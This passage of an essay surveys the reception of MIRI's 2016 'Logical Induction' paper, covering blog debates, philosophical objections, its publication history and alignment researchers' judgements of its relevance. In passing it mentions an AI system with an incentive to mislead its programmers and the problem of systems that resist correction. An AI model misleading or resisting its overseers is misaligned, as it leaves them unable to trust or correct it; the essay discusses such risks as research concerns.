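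Aaronson was more critical of a deep learning paper by Henry Lin and Max Tegmark that he mentioned in the same post. He wrote that it seemed to express many standard insights in a different language, and that one of its claims confused him. Because he did not praise everything, his good opinion of logical induction is some evidence in its favor, especially since the definition of a trader depends on computational complexity, his own field. But he did not assess the proofs or say whether he had checked them.

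He had invited readers to discuss the paper, but only five of the post's 81 responses dealt with the subject, not counting automatic links, and many of the others were about the election. One of the five came from "gentzen", who disclaimed any expertise but admired the paper's scholarship. Its account of earlier work had led gentzen to Frank Ramsey's essay on probability. Gentzen also thought the paper treated Gödel's theorem correctly, unlike a well-known book on probability by the physicist E. T. Jaynes.

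### Yuan's post and Corfield's objection

Yuan had published a longer account, mostly explaining the criterion, on 19 September at the n-Category Café, a group blog on mathematics and philosophy. He was "excited about this circle of ideas" and hoped that mathematicians would pay more attention to them. He also wondered, very speculatively by his own account, whether logical induction might explain the informal probabilistic arguments that mathematicians make about hard conjectures, such as a recent argument by Boklan and Conway that nobody will find another Fermat prime.

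When a reader asked how the algorithm worked, another reader, Oscar Cunningham, correctly outlined it the same day, including the combined trader, the need for continuous strategies and the use of Brouwer's theorem. MIRI had argued in 2013 that outsiders could quickly grasp clearly stated mathematics. At least one did here, although outlining the algorithm is much less than checking the proof.

The main objection came from David Corfield, a philosopher who had written about degrees of belief in mathematics. One of his examples was the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes. The mathematician John Morgan had recalled that experts were undecided about it until William Thurston proposed a broader conjecture that included it. Thurston's evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, yet it persuaded experts that both were true. Corfield wanted to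 know what makes such a change of mind reasonable. He noted that the paper offered very little about directing effort at particular claims, and asked whether the source of a mathematician's reasoned belief in a conjecture was not "one of the most interesting aspects of this field".

The mathematician Mike Shulman (not the Carl Shulman who bet against Lewis) did not at first see the connection. A logical inductor cannot go looking for evidence about a chosen claim, but this seemed to him a different matter from what makes a belief reasonable. Corfield explained that he had in mind a professional's hunch that two things are alike, before any theory connects them. Leonhard Euler's work on the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … was such a case. Euler treated (sin x)/x as if it were an ordinary polynomial and wrote it as a product with one factor for each pair of its roots ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on:

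(sin x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

The series for the same function begins 1 − x²/6. Comparing the x² terms gives a sum of π²/6, which is correct. Karl Weierstrass proved the theorem that justifies the factorisation much later, using concepts Euler did not have. Why was Euler entitled to expect the resemblance to polynomials to hold?

Shulman asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that in a certain sense it could. Suppose a fast program can list two sequences of statements, each about a different kind of mathematical object. The statements are hard to settle, but the nth statement in one sequence is usually true when the nth in the other is. The inductor's probabilities for each pair will then move together, except where it can predict the differences. Shulman found this interesting, "at least philosophically",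 and took it as some indication that people could learn something about analogies from the theory. But he doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians care about could be written as two matching lists.

Benson-Tilsen agreed and gave a second argument that doesn't rely on lists. If human mathematicians repeatedly make creative leaps that turn out to be right, presumably some fast program could make the same predictions and bet on them. A logical inductor must eventually do at least as well as that program, or the program would exploit it.

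This is a fair reading of the theorem, but it does not give Corfield what he asked for. Euler's leap concerned one function, and the Poincaré conjecture is one statement, but the criterion allows a logical inductor to be badly wrong about any finite number of statements. The argument also treats the mathematician's skill as a program that already exists. It guarantees that the market will eventually match that skill but does not explain what the skill consists of.

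Yuan answered that how people use analogies is probably a matter for cognitive science, whereas the paper is about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. The distinction is useful, but Corfield's question is partly about ideal reasoning too. He asked what makes a belief reasonable, and an ideal reasoner would also need an answer to that.

Corfield also gave a small example of the kind of calculation he wanted. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50 per cent sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, your formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. You think there was a 10 per cent chance that the formula would be wrong and still pass this test. By Bayes' theorem, your confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. You already knew the area of the ring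 and have learned only that your formula agrees with it. Yuan agreed that this puzzle about old evidence arises from logical omniscience. Corfield's calculation is easy to follow and, unlike any theorem about logical inductors, applies to a single formula today. However, it depends on the 10 per cent figure, and his method provides no way to choose that figure.

### What Tao and Baez said

Terence Tao, a Fields medalist like Timothy Gowers, left one comment under Yuan's post. He mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to model logical uncertainty with a "Bayesian" form of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. He said the idea did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. Tao did not mention logical induction, so his comment suggests that the problem interested him but does not show what he thought of MIRI's solution.

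The mathematical physicist John Baez said that he had nothing to contribute "except a buzzphrase", bounded rationality. Economists use the term for models of people who have limited capacity to think and must take into account the time and effort it requires. Baez expected the idea to be important for a theory of probability in mathematics and for AI that can do mathematics, and he recommended reading economists' work on it.

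Soares replied that he was "pretty hopeful" that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality. He asked Baez where he would like to see it go and listed some open questions, including how to choose which computations are worth running. Nobody answered. Baez's suggestion and Corfield's complaint concern the same gap, which is that a logical inductor does not weigh the computation a claim requires against the benefit of thinking about it.

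### Leifer's objection to the problem itself

Matt Leifer, a physicist, argued in a comment on Aaronson's post that the paper tried to solve a pseudo-problem. He wrote as a subjective Bayesian, someone who takes probabilities to be personal degrees of belief and requires only that they be consistent with each other. The usual Dutch book argument forbids any bet that is guaranteed to lose, but Leifer had always read it as forbidding any bet that the person *believes* is guaranteed to lose. On his reading, rationality never required logical omniscience, so mathematicians can rationally bet on the Riemann hypothesis, for example by spending their careers looking for a proof, even if the axioms refute it.

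Leifer accepted that this weakens standard probability theory somewhat. The rule for adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive events now applies only if the person believes that the events are mutually exclusive. He thought this was right. For example, someone betting on the colour of the next car may assume that it can't be both red and green, then see a red car with green racing stripes. He did not think that every rational person must learn from patterns. In his view, logical induction describes one structure that a person's beliefs might have, under which it would make sense to learn from patterns in mathematics.

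A commenter called Corey replied that the people who care about probabilities for formal statements are trying to make AI provably safe, so beliefs stated in ordinary language are no use to them. This is historically wrong, because Good, Hacking and Eells worked on the problem long before AI safety was a research field. Corey also appealed to Cox's theorem, which derives the laws of probability from a few assumptions about how degrees of plausibility should behave. But Leifer had already said he would give up those laws wherever they did not apply, so he could reject one of the assumptions.

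Benson-Tilsen's reply was better. He agreed with Leifer that a reasoner may be uncertain about mathematics and that probabilities are the right way to express this. He saw the problem as how to replace the old rules, since no program can compute beliefs that fully obey them. Leifer's repair was close to one Hacking had proposed in 1967. Eells had pointed out that Hacking's version penalises people only for contradicting what they already know, so it gives them no incentive to discover anything new. Logical induction is stricter because it requires that fast bookmakers be unable to exploit the reasoner again and again.

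Leifer is right that it is easy to permit uncertainty about mathematics, but his reading supplies no standard for the beliefs it permits. Suppose someone is almost certain that each distant digit of pi is a 7, and treats the digits as unrelated, so no result changes her opinion of the next. As the results come in she will be wrong about nine times in ten, and she can go on like this for ever without accepting a bet she believes is sure to lose. A logical inductor cannot keep making this mistake for ever. A thorough subjectivist may answer that she is entitled to her opinions. The disagreement is then about whether rationality requires people to learn from experience, an old question that the theorem does not settle.

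In the short run, however, Leifer's rule is stricter, because it forbids a bettor to accept a bet today that she knows will lose, while a logical inductor may accept such bets on any finite number of days. Benson-Tilsen also argued that mathematics, unlike the physical world, has an objective standard for judging reasoners, based on which statements are provable and which are refutable. This standard does not cover statements that are neither, though a logical inductor assigns probabilities to those as well. He conceded that the criterion "does not seem particularly Bayesian" and said that researchers were still trying to understand it in a philosophically cleaner way.

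### How independent the commentators were

Gregory Lewis had complained in October 2016 that the bloggers who discussed the paper were already in MIRI's sphere of influence. He was right about Yuan, who had been an unpaid intern at MIRI in the summer of 2013, had attended three of its early research workshops and had occasionally been paid to tutor its staff. Soares confirmed these ties in the discussion under MIRI's fundraising appeal, but Yuan's post does not mention them.

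Lewis had a weaker case for a connection between Aaronson and MIRI. Soares said that MIRI was on good terms with Aaronson but had never worked with him, and Lewis apologised in case he had overstated the connection. Aaronson was, however, sympathetic to the approach. He had earlier argued for bringing complexity theory into the study of logical uncertainty, and Garrabrant and colleagues call that argument "compelling" in the shorter version of their paper. He was therefore likely to welcome a paper that measures good reasoning against bookmakers with limited computing time. His praise would have been more surprising, and so more informative, if he had previously doubted the approach, though his sympathy was not a conflict of interest.

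Ties to MIRI matter little in judging Yuan's explanation of the criterion, which anyone can check against the paper, but they matter more in judging his enthusiasm. They also matter in judging the two threads as a whole, because nearly all the sustained defence of the paper came from Benson-Tilsen, Soares and Yuan. The academics with no known connection to MIRI mostly asked questions, raised objections or mentioned other work.

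An academic outside decision theory and AI also told Lewis that respect for MIRI's work was steadily rising in universities, even among people one might not expect to know of it. This report was second-hand and concerned MIRI in general.

### Publication

That autumn, a reader asked whether the result would appear in a journal or at a conference. MIRI replied that it was submitting the paper to journals and would announce any change. It thought work like logical induction could lead to academic collaborations. Garrabrant and colleagues had already posted the paper on 21 September in the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive where computer scientists share reports.

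MIRI reported in August 2017 that it had presented a shorter version of the work at the 16th Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), a meeting for researchers in computer science, economics, logic and philosophy. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote this version partly for philosophers. They place the criterion in a line of work by Good, Hacking, Garber and Eells, and state that logical inductors satisfy several conditions that Eells had named. They call their proposal "a partial solution" and admit that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". One can prove that the prices eventually reach the right values, but it is hard to tell which piece of evidence justified a particular change in price.

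The full paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. On MIRI's undated web page for it, Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a preprint, meaning a paper released before journal review. This is poor evidence that referees found a mistake, because MIRI had less reason than a university department to want a journal article and had said that it did not wish to recreate academia's pressure to publish. But journal referees would have had to examine the long proofs, while the conference version omits them all and refers readers to the full paper. The conference's acceptance of the paper suggests that specialists thought the result worth hearing about, but confidence that the proofs are correct has to come from people who chose to work through them.

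### Philosophers on logical omniscience

Philosophers have kept writing about logical omniscience since 2016, and some of the closest work starts from older ideas. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) develops Hacking's proposal, and so in effect Leifer's, into a fuller theory. He imagines a first-year student who must fill in a four-row truth table to find out whether a formula of elementary logic is always true. The student is surely not irrational to be unsure at first and to grow more confident with each row.

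Pettigrew calls a world personally possible for someone if they have not yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other means. A world with only finitely many prime numbers may be personally possible for someone who has never seen the proof that there are infinitely many. He holds that a choice is irrational if some alternative would be better in every personally possible world, so a bet that loses only in worlds the person has not thought through does not count against them. Learning a theorem rules out worlds just as seeing a goat in front of you does.

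This resembles logical induction, in which the worlds that count on a given day are those the deductive process has not yet ruled out. But Pettigrew uses the worlds to ask whether a person's beliefs are defensible now, from her own point of view, while the logical induction criterion uses them to test whether a fast trader could profit from the beliefs without limit over an endless series of days. To criticise people who remain ignorant, Pettigrew adapts a theorem of Good's about the value of gathering information before a decision. Ignorance can then be a fault even when a person's present beliefs fit together, which partly answers Eells's complaint without any bookmakers. When he introduces earlier attempts to weaken the demand for omniscience, Pettigrew cites Hacking, Jeffrey, Garber and Gaifman, but not Garrabrant and his colleagues.

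Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel come closer to the mathematics of logical induction in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), where they ask whether a computable method can assign probabilities to all statements of arithmetic. They write that the literature still has no fully satisfying framework for studying this question, though they say Gaifman and Snir's 1982 framework comes close.

Mercier and colleagues first show that if every truth of arithmetic must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities. Such a formula would pick out exactly the true statements, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this. They then require only that every *provable* statement have probability 1 and that probabilities add up for statements that provably exclude each other. Such probabilities exist, but a program can only approach them through a series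 of estimates, and there is never a way to tell how close the latest estimate is or whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues find this long-run guarantee unsatisfactory, writing that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile", though they concede that statisticians often rely on guarantees of this kind.

The limiting probabilities of a logical inductor are of this kind, so the same criticism applies to them. Results such as provability induction partly answer it, because they also constrain the prices before the limit. But they set no deadline, so they don't help someone who needs a probability by a certain date.

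The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects Leifer's view that there is no real problem. He considers a chess player whose opponent can checkmate with a bishop. The player already knew that the bishop could move there but had not put the information together in the form needed to act on it. Schwarz thinks the central problem is how agents store and retrieve information and how this affects their choices, and he complains that discussions often ignore it. By his standard, logical induction supplies a mechanism, since the traders' budgets record which ways of predicting have worked, but it does not explain how an agent would retrieve the information it needs to choose a move.

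### Interest, endorsement and use

These sources are good evidence that logical induction interested capable people outside MIRI, but they contain fewer endorsements than signs of interest. Aaronson's endorsement is public but brief, and the anonymous researcher who impressed Open Philanthropy gave reasons that outsiders cannot read.

A more detailed endorsement appears in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. The paper concerns a related problem, and its praise reflects an understanding of how the construction works, since it singles out a feature that is easy to miss. A simple betting market would pay out on a statement when someone proved it. If the axioms could neither prove nor refute the statement, shares in it and in its negation would never pay, so their prices would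 add up to $0 instead of $1. Garrabrant and his colleagues avoid this by valuing shares in every world that is still plausible. One of the two statements is true in each such world, so the pair is always worth $1.

Citations alone would be a poor measure of outside opinion, because some come from MIRI. *Embedded Agency* (2019), written at MIRI, cites logical induction as "an early attempt" at a counterpart to Solomonoff induction that covers mathematical uncertainty. This is more cautious than the 2016 announcement, in which Soares wrote that the result closed the gap.

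Use is the strongest of the three responses, since it means that someone's own theorem or method depends on the result. Apart from papers that extend the theory itself, there is little sign that logical induction has been used in this way. Levine (2026) comes closest to proposing a use in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians to work on the subject. He discusses programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate too, and two FairBots do cooperate with each other. But a program that meets an unfamiliar opponent may need to judge how likely cooperation is before it has found a proof. Levine presents logical induction as "one answer", since it could assign a probability to the statement that the opponent will cooperate.

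Levine does not develop the suggestion, and it has a familiar problem. An opponent's choice in one game is a single statement, and the theorem does not guarantee anything about single statements. He ends his discussion with an open problem about how long the proofs behind FairBot's cooperation have to be, which a mathematician could solve without knowing anything about logical induction.

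## How alignment researchers judged its relevance

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety research, published his own view of agent foundations research a few months before the $3.75 million grant. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), he asked whether a mature theory of ideal reasoning would help anyone build safe AI systems. Colleagues, advisers and MIRI staff had disagreed with parts of a draft, and he thought it very likely that some of his claims were mistaken. He published it without a long revision so that people outside this group could correct him.

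### Why designers might need a theory

Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a clear account of its reasons. In the version he found most compelling, advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once some systems become capable enough. On this view, designers who have no satisfying account of how such a system should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to cause a catastrophe. Designers should therefore understand what they are doing before they build the system.

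Soares called this a decent summary but softened the claim about minor mistakes. He worried about early choices that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. That decision still causes security holes. He did not think the code had to be free of bugs or proven safe.

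He also did not expect a careful team's project to end in catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the team would fail to build advanced AI, or would see plainly that its system was misaligned and not know how to fix it. A theory of reasoning would be useful to a team in the second situation.

Logical uncertainty is relevant because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world must deal with both facts it has not observed and consequences it has not worked out. Designers who understand only the first kind of uncertainty will have to guess more, and Soares thought a solution would be particularly hard to improvise late in a project. He had some failures in mind, such as a system with an incentive to mislead its programmers, and he expected a better basic understanding to help with many of them at once.

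Capable systems almost certainly have to cope with logical uncertainty. Dewey gave the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which has to judge positions without working through every possible continuation. But AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in March 2016, six months before *Logical Induction* came out, so a system can evidently handle logical uncertainty very well even if its designers have no general theory of it.

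AlphaGo is weaker evidence against Soares's claim that designers need the theory to know whether a system's reasoning serves the goal they intended. AlphaGo's only goal was to win at Go, and its designers could check whether it won. Dewey suggested the more useful test of whether MIRI's theory could explain how systems like AlphaGo might fail.

### Dewey's estimates

Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and Solomonoff induction are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, and that people should be very worried about an advanced system unless they have some description of what it is doing that gives them confidence in it. But he doubted that agent foundations research would supply such a description. The table gives his estimates, which he presented as rough.

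| Claim | Dewey's estimate |
|---|---|
| The theory will apply to early advanced AI systems | 25% |
| A mature theory would significantly help to align them, if little other alignment research took place | 20% |
| Other research, especially learning to reason from humans, is more promising | 75% |
| A mature theory would significantly help, allowing for that other research | 10% |

He had several reasons for the low figure in the first row. A theory of this kind might need too much computation, and approximating it to make it usable might remove the properties that made it attractive. Its concepts might also fit real systems badly. A neural network that learns to predict its inputs could in principle be described as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but that description might not help anyone understand how the network works or why it fails. He based much of the 25 per cent on the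 possibility that advanced AI would look quite unlike the machine learning of 2017.

The theory also had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than Dewey would have expected if it were very promising. MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities could explain some of this. But researchers at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley had taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility, the problem of designing systems that let people correct them. Dewey therefore took the lack of interest in agent foundations as some evidence against the research itself.

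Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance, mostly because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it thought so, yet it had won few advocates among philosophers in general. He acknowledged that this was a counterexample, since it suggested that good work by MIRI could go unrecognised. But he did not think this explained the lack of advocates for the rest of agent foundations, because no comparable group of AI researchers had vouched for it. Open Philanthropy cited one such researcher that October, the anonymous reviewer of *Logical Induction*. That review weakens Dewey's point about advocates, but it does not address his doubts about whether the theory would apply to real systems.

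All these figures concern the whole programme, and Dewey gave no separate estimate for logical uncertainty. He did name it as one of the parts that might be necessary for reliability even if his preferred alternative worked, though he thought this unlikely.

Dewey thought the work had a 10 per cent chance of helping significantly, and he was "excited to support at least some" of it because few other funders or researchers would take it up. He thought that MIRI was already about the right size to go on gathering evidence, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth. He also expected other safety research to do more to bring people into the field. A commenter named Eli argued that if a topic has a 10 per cent chance of being instrumental in avoiding a catastrophe, everyone available should work on it. That follows only if those people have nothing better to work on, and Dewey thought that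 they had better options.

### Learning to reason from humans

In most machine learning, a system develops its own ways of reasoning as a by-product of learning to produce good outputs. Dewey preferred an approach, drawn largely from Paul Christiano's writing, that would directly train the system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps, each of which people had endorsed. The system could also learn the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people use when they are unsure which theory is right, and learn to consult people in unfamiliar situations.

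Christiano argued that such a system would not need to understand people perfectly. Even a very crude model of human wishes is enough to predict that people would not approve of being killed. A system that is only roughly right will ask what to do without manipulating the answer, so it can correct its remaining errors. Dewey thought this approach more robust than a formal theory, which depends on researchers noticing and solving every critical problem before they build anything. If the missing theory did matter, he expected some earlier, weaker systems to fail in ways that revealed the need for it. He admitted that some dangerous failures might appear only in very capable systems.

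Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory, replied that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much public discussion as MIRI's. He also thought its supporters had to explain how a system could keep up with its rivals if its overseers forbade every powerful technique they did not trust.

Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, and that many of their problems would also arise in MIRI's programme. His main example was logical induction. He wrote that logical inductors and Solomonoff induction have reliability problems "analogous to reliability problems for machine learning". Both methods give influence to whatever has predicted well so far, regardless of how it makes its predictions. A trader with an excellent record may still go badly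 wrong on a new kind of question, just as a neural network may fail on inputs unlike those in its training. The trader will then lose money in the market, but someone may already have acted on its disastrous prediction.

Christiano expected the same remedies to work in both settings. Researchers could look inside the predictors, search for cases that make them fail, or act only when several of them agree. He therefore recommended prioritizing these shared difficulties over problems such as logical uncertainty. Dai thought that a flaw in an ideal was a reason to look for a better ideal rather than patch the existing one. Logical induction gives some support to both views. Solomonoff induction does not cover mathematics, and logical induction fixed this defect by replacing the ideal, but the new ideal has the reliability problem that Christiano described.

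Dai also questioned the funder's choice of advisers, who all leaned towards machine learning. Two of them, Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI, which Open Philanthropy had also funded. Someone replied that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach before moving away from it, and that nobody outside MIRI knew the work better. Dai then listed eight people the funder might have consulted. His objection does not address Christiano's argument about reliability.

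### The argument from precedent

Supporters of agent foundations often point to theories that came before the engineering they made possible. Rice and Manheim report that Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a comparison with trying to fly a rocket to the Moon before calculus was invented. Dewey accepted that research into basic confusions has an outstanding record elsewhere in science, and mentioned Maxwell, Einstein and Turing. Soares gave examples closer to AI: Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect. He expected a good model of logical uncertainty to help engineers roughly as Bayesian reasoning already helps people in machine learning.

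Dewey looked for a more specific precedent, a case in which a complete set of axioms for some aspect of reasoning, chosen for their own appeal, had helped someone explain, repair or design an AI system. He found none. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the closest to MIRI's work, but neither seemed to have been useful in real systems. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. He thought work on logical uncertainty could plausibly inspire people too, but MIRI was claiming much more than that. He acknowledged that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough, and said that successful attempts would be most likely to raise his estimate.

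Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching a tree of possible moves, so someone who knew those ideas gained little from the combination.

The two men were comparing agent foundations with different kinds of theory. Bayes's theorem and Shannon's measure of information are components that engineers use, not complete descriptions of an ideal AI system. Logical induction might become such a component, since other researchers can use its criterion without its algorithm. But when Soares announced the result in 2016, he compared it to Solomonoff induction, which has had little practical influence. The comparison with Bayes and Pearl is a hope about how people will use the theory later.

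A commenter named Kaj proposed a more modest precedent. Software in which several processes change the same data at once is hard to design, because the processes may overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Engineers developed temporal logic to state precisely what such software should do, for example that a process that requests a resource will eventually get it. Temporal logic helps them with this one difficult part of the design, though not with making the program fast or pleasant to use. It also shows that a guarantee without a deadline can be useful, because "eventually" rules out waiting forever.

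Other critics doubt that there is a precise theory to find. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if people can build at least two further levels of theory or engineering on top of it. The safety researcher Rohin Shah expects that MIRI's theories will never be that precise. For anyone to build a safe system using logical induction, it would have to support an efficient method, and that method would have to support a working agent. Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, wrote in a summary of Christiano's views that he saw reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be messy.

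The same dispute continued in August 2026 in the comments on *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's retrospective of alignment research. One commenter thought that intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, and that any such theory would need absurdly simplified assumptions. A defender answered that people could have said the same of motion before Newton or of life before Darwin, because a confusing subject looks messy whether or not a simple theory exists. This is a good reply to anyone certain that no theory will be found, but a weaker reason to expect one. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and the defender conceded that no one has ever found a simple theory for some fields.

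According to Rice and Manheim, the full case holds only if AI safety matters, safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the arguments from deconfusion, precise specification and prediction succeeds. Logical induction is evidence that precise theories can be found, at least for one part of reasoning. It is not evidence about whether anyone can use them for alignment or how likely machine learning research is to succeed.

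### What a guarantee in the limit is worth

The most detailed criticism of the theorem itself came from the blogger nostalgebraist, who also took part in a discussion on MIRI's research forum as IAFF User 240. Nostalgebraist argued that the logical induction criterion discards all information about speed. It prevents any trader from making unlimited profits, but it sets no deadline for the market to correct the mistake a trader is exploiting. Each trader eventually stops winning, but there need be no day by which they have all stopped. According to a defender of the paper, nostalgebraist compared the algorithm to a program that writes out every possible string of characters in some arbitrary order, which nobody would call a good author even though it will eventually produce a great novel.

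The replies under *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* disagree about how much this matters. The defender, who had written a related paper on forecasting, answered that half of theoretical computer science is results about the limit. In learning theory, for instance, researchers can prove that the neural network that best fits the data will predict well, given enough data. Finding that network is computationally intractable, so engineers use a cruder method, which works although nobody fully knows why. He or she thought logical induction might likewise have efficient counterparts for a large class of ordinary problems. That is possible, but engineers did not derive their cruder method from the theorem.

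Another commenter, Alex, thought the comparison too generous. Results about the limit are encouraging when similar results tend to hold for realistic amounts of time, and he argued that this is impossible for a logical inductor's final probabilities. If a program could calculate how many days to wait until the price of any given sentence was within 0.25 of its limit, it could wait that long and put the sentence on a list if its price was above 0.5. The list would include every theorem, since the prices of theorems approach 1, and no refutable sentences, since their prices approach 0. But logicians have proved that no program can separate the theorems of arithmetic from the refutable sentences in this way, so no program can calculate the waiting time.

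The defender agreed but said no method could do better. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a million days, nobody can tell them apart sooner, and people also take longer to notice complicated patterns than simple ones. A third commenter, who used logical induction in research, explained why no single deadline could cover all traders. Some traders have facts built into them that are very hard to compute. However long the market has run, one of these traders will contain a true statement to which the market still assigns a very low probability, and can make a large profit by betting on it.

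This commenter pointed out that the construction does limit how much each trader can win, though not when. The limit is easy to calculate from the paper's own algorithm. The combined firm's total gains stay below $1, and all the capped traders together can cost it at most $2. So no trader can contribute more than $3 to the firm's gains. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b), so its own winnings must stay below

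3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

For a trader with a budget of $10, the bound is about $3.1 million if the trader is tenth on the list and a 34-digit number if it is hundredth. The market cannot keep making the same mistake forever, but the bound doesn't help anyone who needs good probabilities soon, unless the traders that matter come very early in the list. The defender suggested giving more weight to simpler programs, on the usual assumption that simple patterns matter more. This would tighten the bound for simple traders and answer the complaint that the order is arbitrary.

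The commenter who explained the limit considered the criterion "pretty good". A single trader can look for many kinds of proof and many statistical patterns at once, so preventing even one from exploiting the inductor is a substantial achievement. But the commenter doubted that any practical algorithm would look much like a logical inductor, because finding fixed points is so hard.

### A co-author's scores

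In 2016 Andrew Critch presented logical induction to effective altruists as progress in AI alignment. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten research areas on their usefulness for preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Agent foundations received 3 out of 10 and came seventh. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, and accountability in machine learning each received 8.

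Critch gave agent foundations a much higher score, 8 out of 10, for its educational value, and no other area on his list scored as high. He thought it was the best at exposing faulty assumptions in people's approaches to safety. He also considered it extremely neglected, and guessed that MIRI had made about half of the world's progress in it.

The low score for usefulness combines two opposite judgements. Critch expected AI systems to make enormous numbers of decisions, so each kind of decision would have to be extraordinarily safe. To be even 55 per cent sure that a million operations will all avoid a catastrophe, one needs to be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each. He therefore thought that a close understanding of agents and their decisions could be extremely helpful if researchers applied it to real ethical problems. But he also thought that companies could use the same understanding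 to manipulate people, and that general contributions might simply make AI more powerful. He recommended applying the theory to areas such as interpretability and fairness.

Critch was not quite retreating from his 2016 talk. He distinguishes alignment, which usually means getting one system to do what one person or institution wants, from the safety of a society full of AI systems and competing institutions, and he worried that progress on alignment would not be enough to make such a society safe. He gave preference learning, in which a system learns what a person wants, only 1 out of 10, although it is much closer than agent foundations to the approach Dewey favoured. Critch called his scores "entirely subjective" and did not score logical induction separately. Still, he knew the theorem well, and four years after the talk he valued this kind of research more for what it teaches than for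 its direct effect on safety.

Some MIRI researchers also defended the programme without promising a usable design. Rice and Manheim quote Abram Demski, who wrote in 2018 that he did not believe there was one true theory of rationality. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while people remained so confused about intelligence and agency. On that view, a theorem can be worthwhile even if it never becomes part of an AI system, but it is hard to say how much confusion must be cleared up before the research has succeeded.

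### Who would use the theory

A theory of reasoning cannot make AI safer unless the people who build AI use it. In the 2026 discussion, Dai wrote that MIRI had planned around 2013 to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team, and that he could find no clear retraction until much later. He added that Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him that MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push towards advanced AI. Ngo asked for a source for the claim that the plan still stood in 2016, and Dai's evidence is partly second-hand. If Dai is right, MIRI did not need to persuade the rest of the industry to adopt its theory, so the lack of interest from other AI researchers is less damaging to the original plan.

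Developers built today's systems by making neural networks larger. In a later instalment of *What just happened?*, Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, writes that the field has come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In 2017, Dewey said that agent foundations would be less likely to apply if advanced AI arrived soon and resembled the machine learning of the time. By that reasoning, his 25 per cent estimate should now be lower.

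The alternative has not gone as Dewey hoped either. Ngo argues that Christiano's proposals for safe reasoning quickly lost their connection to the engineering that Christiano and his colleagues did at OpenAI, where they trained language models on human feedback. That training made the models more useful and helped to produce ChatGPT, though Christiano has disputed how much it mattered to ChatGPT's success. Dewey's final figure of 10 per cent depended on the expectation that other research would probably be enough, so any disappointment with that research makes agent foundations look better by comparison, though it does not make the theory any easier to apply to a neural network.

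Ngo thinks MIRI and Christiano both overlooked that an understanding of intelligence might help people align a neural network that others had built without it. In his view, they treated that understanding only as a way to build an aligned system from scratch. This other possible use is why he is now excited about agent foundations. In 2020, according to Rice and Manheim, he argued that machine learning research could also reduce confusion and that agent foundations might not be the best way to do so.

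An early contributor to agent foundations disagreed with Ngo in the comments. MIRI's researchers had built on this person's result about cooperation between programs. The contributor saw little connection between agent foundations and the alignment of the systems that companies are developing now, and called it "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. This opinion carries more weight than it would from a rival, because someone who loves the work and has contributed to it has little motive to play down its importance. Ngo was describing a strategy that he hopes will work, not a result.

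If it did work, it might also help people build more powerful AI. Dai has given this risk as a reason for abandoning his own decision theory research, and the defender of *Logical Induction* thought it was probably good that nobody knew an efficient version of the algorithm. Ngo believes that conceptual research helps alignment much more than it helps AI development in general, but he admitted under his first post that he had yet to make the argument properly. Taylor was sceptical of the distinction between the two as people currently draw it.

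## Theory that built on the result

Basic research usually shows its value through later research, so one way to judge logical induction is by what other theorists have done with it. When MIRI announced the result in 2016, it saw a good chance of new lines of study in metamathematics (the mathematical study of formal systems), decision theory, game theory and computational reflection (the study of programs that reason about programs like themselves). Soares was more cautious about counterfactual reasoning, which is reasoning about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

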